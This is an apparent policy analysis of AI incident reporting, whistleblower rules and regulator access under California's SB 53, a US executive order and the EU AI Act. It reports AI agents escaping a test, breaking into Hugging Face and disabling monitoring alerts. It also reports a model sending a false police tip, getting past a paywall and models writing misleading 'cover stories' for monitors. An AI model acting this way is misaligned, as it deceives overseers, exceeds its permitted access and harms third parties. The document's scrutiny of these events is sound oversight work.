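Neither the cover of the complaint nor news reports of the case list SB 53 among the claims. A violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" practices and so lets a plaintiff use a violation of another statute to prove its case.

Bonta had reasons to use older laws, which avoid most of the difficulties of a case under SB 53. The state's own emergency office had said that the breach was not reportable, so accusing OpenAI of failing to report it would have been awkward. If accused of making false statements, OpenAI would have argued that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would have raised the unsettled question of which framework binds it.

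They carry smaller fines, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, well below the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state could count violations in other ways, but the fines probably matter less than the other remedies Bonta is seeking. He wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order the company to change how it works.

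OpenAI's published promises still matter in the case because they give the state a specific commitment to compare with the company's conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. Headwaters Wire says one of the internal policies OpenAI allegedly broke was the Preparedness Framework, which the state reportedly says called for continuous monitoring that OpenAI did not put in place. The Midas Project had made this kind of consistency objection before, but now a court has to hear it. The state uses the alleged broken promise as evidence of deception, so it does not have to prove a breach of SB 53. The evidence of what OpenAI did came from the victim, OpenAI's later admissions and the investigation.

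### OpenAI's reply, and what remains unproved

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. In another part of the statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases of misalignment.

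Much of this is true, and the point about other laboratories is somewhat persuasive. California learned many of the facts in its complaint from what OpenAI published, and a company that had said nothing might not be facing a lawsuit. But OpenAI could still have misled people about its own problems even if its competitors have similar ones, and the quoted statement doesn't explain the difference between 27 and 80. Vinyas thinks that if OpenAI did obstruct the investigation, it is hard to believe its public appeals for transparency are sincere. That seems fair, but the two sides dispute whether OpenAI obstructed it.

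OpenAI acknowledges that its agents escaped from a test, compromised its research systems and broke into Hugging Face. It denies or has not accepted the other claims, including that the attack was foreseeable, that it ignored warnings and that it deceived the public. The resident can repeat the accepted facts with confidence, but she should present the other claims as allegations until a court rules on them or OpenAI concedes them. She may learn much more from the evidence if the case goes to trial, but the parties could settle and leave most of it unpublished.

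Boone reports that OpenAI later said, in early October, that its internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This appears closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack was, because it concerns the developer's own monitoring and seems to have happened during ordinary internal use. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, or it may have decided that the agents were not being deceptive or that the risk had not materially increased. The resident cannot find out which, because both a report and the absence of one would be confidential.

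### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem without a lawsuit. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

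In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and other coverage reported that the police system had marked the tip as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In another case that the nonprofits cite, Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

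The false tip did little harm, but it shows another limit of the incident categories. Nobody was injured, so the categories that require harm do not apply. The remaining category covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so a model that lies to its developer's monitoring system may trigger a report, but one that lies to a police force about a murder does not. The legislature chose this wording because it was concerned with models that escape supervision, but many people would probably consider the lie to the police more serious.

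The delay also shows how much disclosure depends on the developer's own monitoring, since even a company that intends to disclose everything can't report what it hasn't detected. The police had the tip for two months and had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it. Hugging Face was better placed because a break-in is easier to notice than a web form filled in with false information.

Anthropic published its incidents voluntarily, but OpenAI did the same with 27 of its own, so voluntary publication doesn't show that Anthropic is more open. An investigator then obtained a second number from OpenAI, which outsiders could compare with the published one. They have no second number for Anthropic, so they can't tell whether its account is complete.

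### Proposals to change incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena want the law to require reports of events that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control and theft of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Their main objection to the current definition is that a developer must report an event only after establishing that it involved deception and increased catastrophic risk, although people often need the report to establish those things.

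They also want regulators to have limited power to refine the rules and to investigate. A regulator could then ask how the test environment worked, when the company detected the problem and whether it had seen warnings, instead of accepting a short description.

The obvious objection is that a small state office could receive more reports than it can read, and miss a serious one, if companies really are looking into thousands of events. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports short, letting companies submit many of them periodically, and accepting a brief notice during an emergency, with a fuller account later. They would also let companies anonymize and combine reports, so that a developer is not punished for finding its own mistakes.

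Some of these changes would help the state more than the resident. If companies could report in anonymized batches, officials might see a trend that outsiders could not connect to a particular developer. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, academics and online sceptics, raised many of the most useful questions about the breach within days, and they want governments to be able to publish information where appropriate. That power matters most to outsiders. A short public notice after each serious incident, with the developer's name, the date and a count of similar events, would have revealed the gap between 27 and 80 without exposing technical details an attacker could use.

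Others think California should have passed a stronger law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He was defending his own work and running for Congress at the time, and in July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Calvin argues that SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits. Unlike an incident report, an audit might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before the attack. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, did not regret doing so and said the federal government should regulate the training methods he blames for the incident.

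OpenAI's leaders had also opposed SB 1047. In August, after the breach, they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. The request may have been sincere, and it also suited a company that wanted its competitors to face the same disclosure duties. No amendment appears to have followed. When Mission Local asked about the criticism in September, the governor's office defended the law, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

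## What the public learns about unreleased models

California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If a company's own staff use a new model for six months before anyone else can, the company doesn't have to publish a report during that time, and it never has to publish one if it never releases the model. At least one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

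There are good reasons to tie disclosure to release. Release happens on a known date, gives customers and criminals their first chance to use the model, and lets outsiders start testing the company's claims. Internal use has no such date. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a company can keep training and changing a model that its staff already use.

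A developer's staff may give an unreleased model far more access than any customer would. They may use it to write the code that trains the next model, produce training data or run safety tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model in that position could manipulate safety research, plant security flaws in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Someone might also steal the model, or a few insiders might misuse it. These things could happen in the months before a developer publishes a report on release day.

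### What California requires

The framework is the only document about internal use that the law makes public. In it, a large frontier developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models and how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The section, as Public.Law reproduces it, doesn't define "extensively", so developers have some freedom to decide when a review is due. Because the framework describes a general approach, the resident can learn from it that a company reviews its safeguards before wide internal use, but not whether it has done so for a particular model, or whether that model exists.

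Developers send the findings to the Office of Emergency Services in confidential summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must tell the office their schedule in writing, but the section doesn't require the office to approve the schedule or anyone to publish it, so outsiders can't tell when a summary is late.

Few officials will read the internal-use summaries. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office may share incident and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but the committee doesn't list the summaries among the reports the office may share. The state's yearly public reports don't even have to include the number of summaries it received.

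No such number appears to be public so far. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for confidential submissions but gives no figures. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the resident can't find out whether every large developer has filed on time or some have filed nothing. The ban on false statements seems to cover what a developer tells the office, but only the officials who read the summaries could notice a false one. New York also requires quarterly summaries and keeps them confidential, according to Charnock and colleagues.

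### What developers could disclose

Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what information about internal use developers should report or publish. Charnock and colleagues argue that this missing instruction is the most important one. Their paper lists questions in four categories, and they consider what could go wrong if developers answered them in public.

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Main risk of publishing it |
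|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking; how much computing power goes to them | Competitors learn about research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Competitors learn about proprietary methods |
| Safety measures | What monitoring is in place; how the company has tried to defeat it | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid it |
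| Governance | Which uses the company bans; roughly how many employees have access | The company may avoid looking for problems it would have to publish |

The paper counts a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. This is wider than the usual definition, which covers only models that outsiders can't use. The wider definition makes sense because a public model can do harm inside the company if staff give it more freedom than customers can.

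Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think bring large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- broadly how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

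Under one proposal, companies would issue a new report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of unreleased models changed significantly. The public would get a high-level version, and regulators or independent evaluators would get the details.

The second item would help the resident most. If a company said that its internal model was much better at biology than the one it sells, she could ask which staff may use it and whether the usual filters apply. At present she may not know that the internal model is better.

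Outsiders without access to unreleased models can't check what a developer says about them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could then understate its risks. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators and others can use if a safety claim later proves wrong. That is less reassuring for outsiders, because the frameworks describe methods, while the findings are in the confidential summaries.

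### The case for secrecy

Describing a safeguard in detail can weaken it. An attacker who knows how a company monitors its models can plan around the monitors, and a misaligned model that has read the description might do the same. Charnock and colleagues accept this. They say a company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weakness, but the design of a particular monitoring system should go in a confidential report.

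The paper also warns that disclosure could encourage racing. If one company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. The paper suggests publishing only rough figures, or giving them to regulators and evaluators in confidence. Overall, it argues that greater transparency poses a minimal risk of racing because it also improves outside oversight. This argument is incomplete because better oversight of one company wouldn't stop another from speeding up. But none of the four priority disclosures reveals how a company divides its computing power, so a legislature could require all of them and still avoid the clearest racing risk.

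There is a strong case for keeping a monitor's workings secret, but only a weak one for hiding the existence of a more powerful model, which companies often announce themselves. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. Every competitor learned from this that Anthropic had a very capable model, but the public learned nothing from the proof about how the company controls it.

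Anthropic has also shown that fuller disclosure is possible. In April it published detailed test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which showed a large improvement in hacking ability, without making the model generally available. It reported that staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development, after a 24-hour period of alignment testing. Charnock and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can share such information safely. The law did not require Anthropic to disclose any of it while the model was used only internally.

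### What employees told Axios

Without such announcements, the public depends on people inside the companies. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from 24 November. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

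Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives did not appreciate how serious the risks were.

In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed what the employees described. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

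Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and the claims about hidden reasoning fit what OpenAI has published about its models' ability to evade monitoring. But the sources are anonymous, worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and "many employees" could mean a small share of thousands. The resident can use the report to ask both companies what happened in the tests, but it names no model, test or date, so she can't use it to show that either company broke its framework or made a false statement.

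If both companies followed the law, they should have sent summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state during 2026. Only a few officials can compare these summaries with the employees' accounts. If the summaries described the same problems, the confidential system would be working as the legislature intended, and if they didn't, the state would have a reason to investigate.

The companies and outside researchers are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That might be safer, but California would then never require a transparency report on the most dangerous models. Some people suggest that companies could keep such models internal and use them to offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics. A customer who typed questions into the model would presumably count as a third party using it. If the company ran the model itself and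 sold only the answers, it could argue that it had never deployed the model.

### What SB 53 protects employees for saying

SB 53 gives some employees a safer way to raise concerns than talking to a reporter. Its main protections apply to a "covered employee", which California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would normally qualify, but an engineer who happened to see something alarming might not.

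Under the next section of the code, reproduced by FindLaw, these employees may report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and false statements. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, so this section would not protect a safety researcher who spoke to Axios, although other laws might.

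Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This demanding standard gives the employee a real advantage.

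### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of the bill extended whistleblower protections to any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to a December 2025 report by the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. Amendments in early September 2025 restricted the new protections to employees in safety roles. The governor's working group had recommended also covering contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, said the change threatened transparency.

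Critics also object to what an employee must believe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. The statute doesn't support the Public Press's report that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law usually protects people only after someone has been hurt. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, and can report a violation of SB 53 even if it has harmed nobody. The definition of a critical safety incident does require past injury, but that definition helps determine who is covered, not what they may report.

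The critics are right that the threshold is high. An employee who expected a model to injure ten people, fewer than the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk, would have to report a violation of SB 53 or rely on another law for protection. New York relies on its existing law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public and sets no minimum number of people harmed.

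Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that the bill's supporters had sought a balance. He said that giving too many people whistleblower protections might lead more of them to use the protections unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. The trade secret argument would be stronger if the law let employees go to the press. A confidential report to the attorney general seems unlikely to give a competitor a trade secret.

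Senator Wiener called the law a bold step because it protects reports about dangerous practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that laws for aviation, railways and health care already protect such reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law but credits it with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of their rights.

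Employees outside safety roles also keep some protection. SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and it expressly preserves their right to report violations of SB 53 itself. The engineer could therefore report that a company had lied about its framework, but she would not have the new protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no rule.

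Even a successful report might not inform the public, because the attorney general's yearly account of whistleblowers' reports must be anonymized.

### The federal government's early access

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order signed in June 2026, gives the federal government its own way to learn about unreleased models. Developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Nondisclosure rules apply. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, says officials use a classified process to test models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for coverage. It also quotes the order as ruling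 out mandatory licensing.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it licensing in practice, because the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, but outsiders still don't know what the government requires before a release.

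The administration finished the detailed rules at the start of August but did not publish them. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for the rules to be released, according to Semafor. Senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

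Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the Trump administration's rules for AI model release under the federal Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

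Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that releasing classified material could gravely damage national security, and that the partner lists came from confidential customer information.

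The argument about partners is fairly persuasive, since a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest spies. It is harder to believe that none of the seven-page framework is safe to publish. The government could describe how long a review takes, who makes the decision and whether a company can appeal without revealing any test questions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

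## What European law gives the public and what it gives the regulator

The European Union also relies on officials to read what the public can't, but its rules specify in much more detail what those officials must receive. The EU's AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these companies' duties through its AI Office. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, have extra duties. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

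The Act states most of these duties in a sentence or two. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, turns them into detailed steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

### Seven documents and their readers

The table below combines the Act's duties with the Code's, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes.

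| Document | Who produces it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers | The AI Office, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All providers | Those companies, normally within 14 days of asking |
| Copyright policy | All providers | The Code encourages a public summary |
| Summary of training content | All providers | The public |
| Safety and security framework | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | The AI Office, in full, within five business days of its completion; sometimes the public, in summary |
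| Model report | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | The AI Office, before release; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Serious-incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Only the summary of training content must be public in every case, and it describes what a model was trained on rather than what it can do.

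The evidence about danger goes to the AI Office. A signatory's framework must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and must estimate when they will pass the highest tier reached so far. The model report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks, what it did about them, and what outside evaluators contributed. At least once a year, a signatory must also review whether it has followed its framework and explain any lapse. That review would be some of the best evidence for a consistency objection, but the Code's publication measure covers only the frameworks and model reports.

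California does almost the opposite, giving the public the framework but not automatically sending officials the unredacted text.

### Publication where it is necessary

Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as an existing one.

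How much a company must publish depends on how "necessary" is read, and the company makes the first judgement. On a narrow reading, a company would publish a summary only when other people need the information to protect themselves, as a hospital might if a model made a certain kind of cyberattack much easier. On a broad reading, nearly every summary is necessary because outside criticism nearly always improves a risk assessment. The broad reading seems better to methodologists who rely on outside criticism, but the Code's condition concerns only risk. Wanting to hold a company to its word therefore gives a member of the public no separate claim to the document.

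OpenAI has published such a summary, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. California would have required OpenAI to publish a framework anyway, so its publication doesn't show that the Code's condition works. System cards include much of the same material as a model report, but readers can't tell how much of the report a card leaves out.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The large Chinese developers were not among the first signatories. The Act still binds companies that have not signed the Code, but they have not promised to publish these summaries.

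### The confidentiality rule

Most of this secrecy comes from Article 78 of the Act, which requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain. The protected interests include trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. An exception applies where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

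The rule protects legitimate secrets, but companies can claim too much. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a warning that companies could obstruct other transparency duties in the Act by treating the basic workings of a system as proprietary. The Commission has some defence against this once it opens a case that could lead to a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a clearly redacted version and briefly describe each piece of information removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a chance to object.

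This is stricter than California's system, in which the developer decides whether a redaction is necessary. But the procedure exists mainly to let an accused company defend itself. The company may see the Commission's file after it receives the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and experts may see nearly all of it unredacted. Nobody else has a right to the file under these rules.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses arrangements in which an authority, instead of the company, handles the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. Its example is *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which a customer failed an automated credit check and could not get a mobile phone contract. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets in such a case must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the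 two sides' interests. The customer could start that process because data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Someone worried about biological weapons has no such right to a model report, because the report isn't about them.

### Asking the Commission for documents

Suppose the resident lives in Lisbon instead of California. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law, gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. She doesn't have to give a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, she can ask it to reconsider and then go to court or to the European Ombudsman.

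If she asked for the model report on a new model, the Commission could probably refuse on several grounds. It can withhold a document whose release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security applies regardless of that interest, so if the Commission withheld the biology tests because they could help an attacker, she could not reply that the public needed to see them. She could only dispute whether releasing them would be dangerous and ask for the harmless parts.

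The courts have also made it easier for the Commission to refuse requests for whole investigation files. In *Commission v EnBW*, a 2014 cartel case, the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that disclosure would do harm, without examining each document. One reason was that competition law gives only certain parties access to the file. The 2026 procedure for AI cases similarly restricts access, so the Commission could argue for the same presumption.

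The resident has a better case for obtaining a model report that is not part of an investigation. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, decided in 2020, the Court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a redacted clinical study report over a drug company's objections. The company had to explain specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. A model report is somewhat like a clinical study report, since both contain a company's own evidence that its product is safe enough. But the medicines agency wanted to release the document, and the Commission might not want to release a model report. No court appears to have ruled on a request for safety documents under the AI Act.

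To show an overriding public interest, the resident would have to explain why these particular documents matter, which is difficult when she hasn't read them. Citing the general value of transparency would not be enough. A smaller request might work better, such as one for the first page of an incident report with everything redacted except the date. That would be enough to show whether a company had reported late.

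### Who may complain and who may raise an alarm

Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report providers of AI *systems* that the office supervises, according to the European Commission's July 2026 press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A system is a product, such as a chatbot, that contains a model. The resident could therefore complain that a developer's chatbot doesn't tell users they are talking to an AI. The tool isn't meant for her complaint that the developer misjudged what the underlying model could do with a virus.

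Under Article 89, only *downstream providers*, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, have a formal right to complain about models. Before the Commission closes a case that began with such a complaint, it must let the complainant respond. People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool. The AI Office promises to treat information from these channels confidentially, which protects the people who use them but keeps the public from learning what they reported.

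A campaign group might be able to complain under Article 89 by becoming a downstream provider. The Act's definition of a provider, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes organizations that offer an AI system free of charge. A group that released a simple free chatbot built on a developer's model could therefore argue that it qualified. The Commission might object to such an artificial arrangement, and it would be odd to require someone with a well-founded complaint to release a chatbot first.

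Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must set out the facts and the reasons for concern, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can then request documents, test the model or ask for measures to reduce the risk. The office has two weeks to decide whether to act, Stieffatre reports in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

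An ordinary citizen can't issue an alert, but she can write to the experts who can. They have no duty to read her letter, but if she persuaded enough of them, the AI Office would have to consider her point. This is closer to Pettit's forum than anything in California's law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is far lower. A company also risks a fine if it gives false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

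Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked companies whose models have systemic risk additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

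Virkkunen would not name the companies that received the safety questions. She said some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. So the companies the public most wanted to know about may have been answering informally, without the risk of a fine that comes with giving a misleading answer to a formal request.

European officials heard about the summer's incidents. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, although California's emergency office thought the attack fell below its reporting threshold. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received that report but refused to say when.

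The date on which OpenAI told the Commission matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September. OpenAI may have complied if it told the Commission promptly, but may not have if it waited until September. An outsider could make a simple, well-supported objection with that date alone, and it is hard to see what trade secret or security interest publishing it would compromise.

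In October the Commission formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. By then Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, as well as about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

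The Commission asked the same question about numbers that California's attorney general says OpenAI would not answer in detail. Officials in Brussels may now have a full list of incidents. If it differs from what OpenAI gave California, the public will find out only if the Commission or California discloses it.

The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The table shows how much of this the public could see by 6 December.

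| Step | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| August requests | The date and main subjects | Who received the safety questions, and their answers |
| OpenAI's report on the Graz wiki | That it exists | Its contents and the date it arrived |
| October requests | The recipients and main subjects | The answers, and what was missing from the earlier documents |
| Formal proceedings | Press reports, based on unnamed sources, that they are likely | Whether the Commission has decided to open them |

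### Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested

The companies may argue that the Act does not cover the incidents at all. It does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market, which means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. Both companies were testing models when the incidents happened, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the incidents are therefore exempt.

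The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for deliberate trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the company had meant to keep them in a closed environment, so it would be a stretch to treat their escape as that kind of test.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Including "development" would achieve little if a provider could ignore everything that happened before release. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that officials are thinking along these lines, since Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that a general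 duty can't override an express exemption.

Whether the exemption applies may depend as much on the facts as on how the law is interpreted. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was fully released that same month. If customers in the EU could already use it, the exemption may not cover that part of the test. The exemption seems much more likely to cover tests of the other model, which OpenAI had not released. If the lawyers are right, Europe's rules have much the same gap for unreleased models as California's.

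### A well-informed regulator or an informed public

The case for giving the evidence to a regulator is strong. The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including the weights, and can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An official with this access could find out whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The resident could not learn this from a system card, however long, and publishing the same evidence might help someone build one. A regulator can also order a company to fix a problem that a reader could only complain about.

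But the AI Office may know less than its powers suggest. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. Uuk describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warn that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. If it can't, the office will get a more detailed account than the public does, but the main reason to believe that account will be that the company could be fined.

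Outsiders also have little evidence for judging how well the office does its job. Four months after its powers began, it had opened no formal proceedings over the summer's incidents. Outsiders can't tell from the public facts whether it was carefully building a case against two companies with excellent lawyers, moving slowly, or reluctant to start a dispute with American companies. The Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society groups, heard about the office's enforcement work in November, so a few outsiders can question officials directly, but the resident depends on them to raise her questions.

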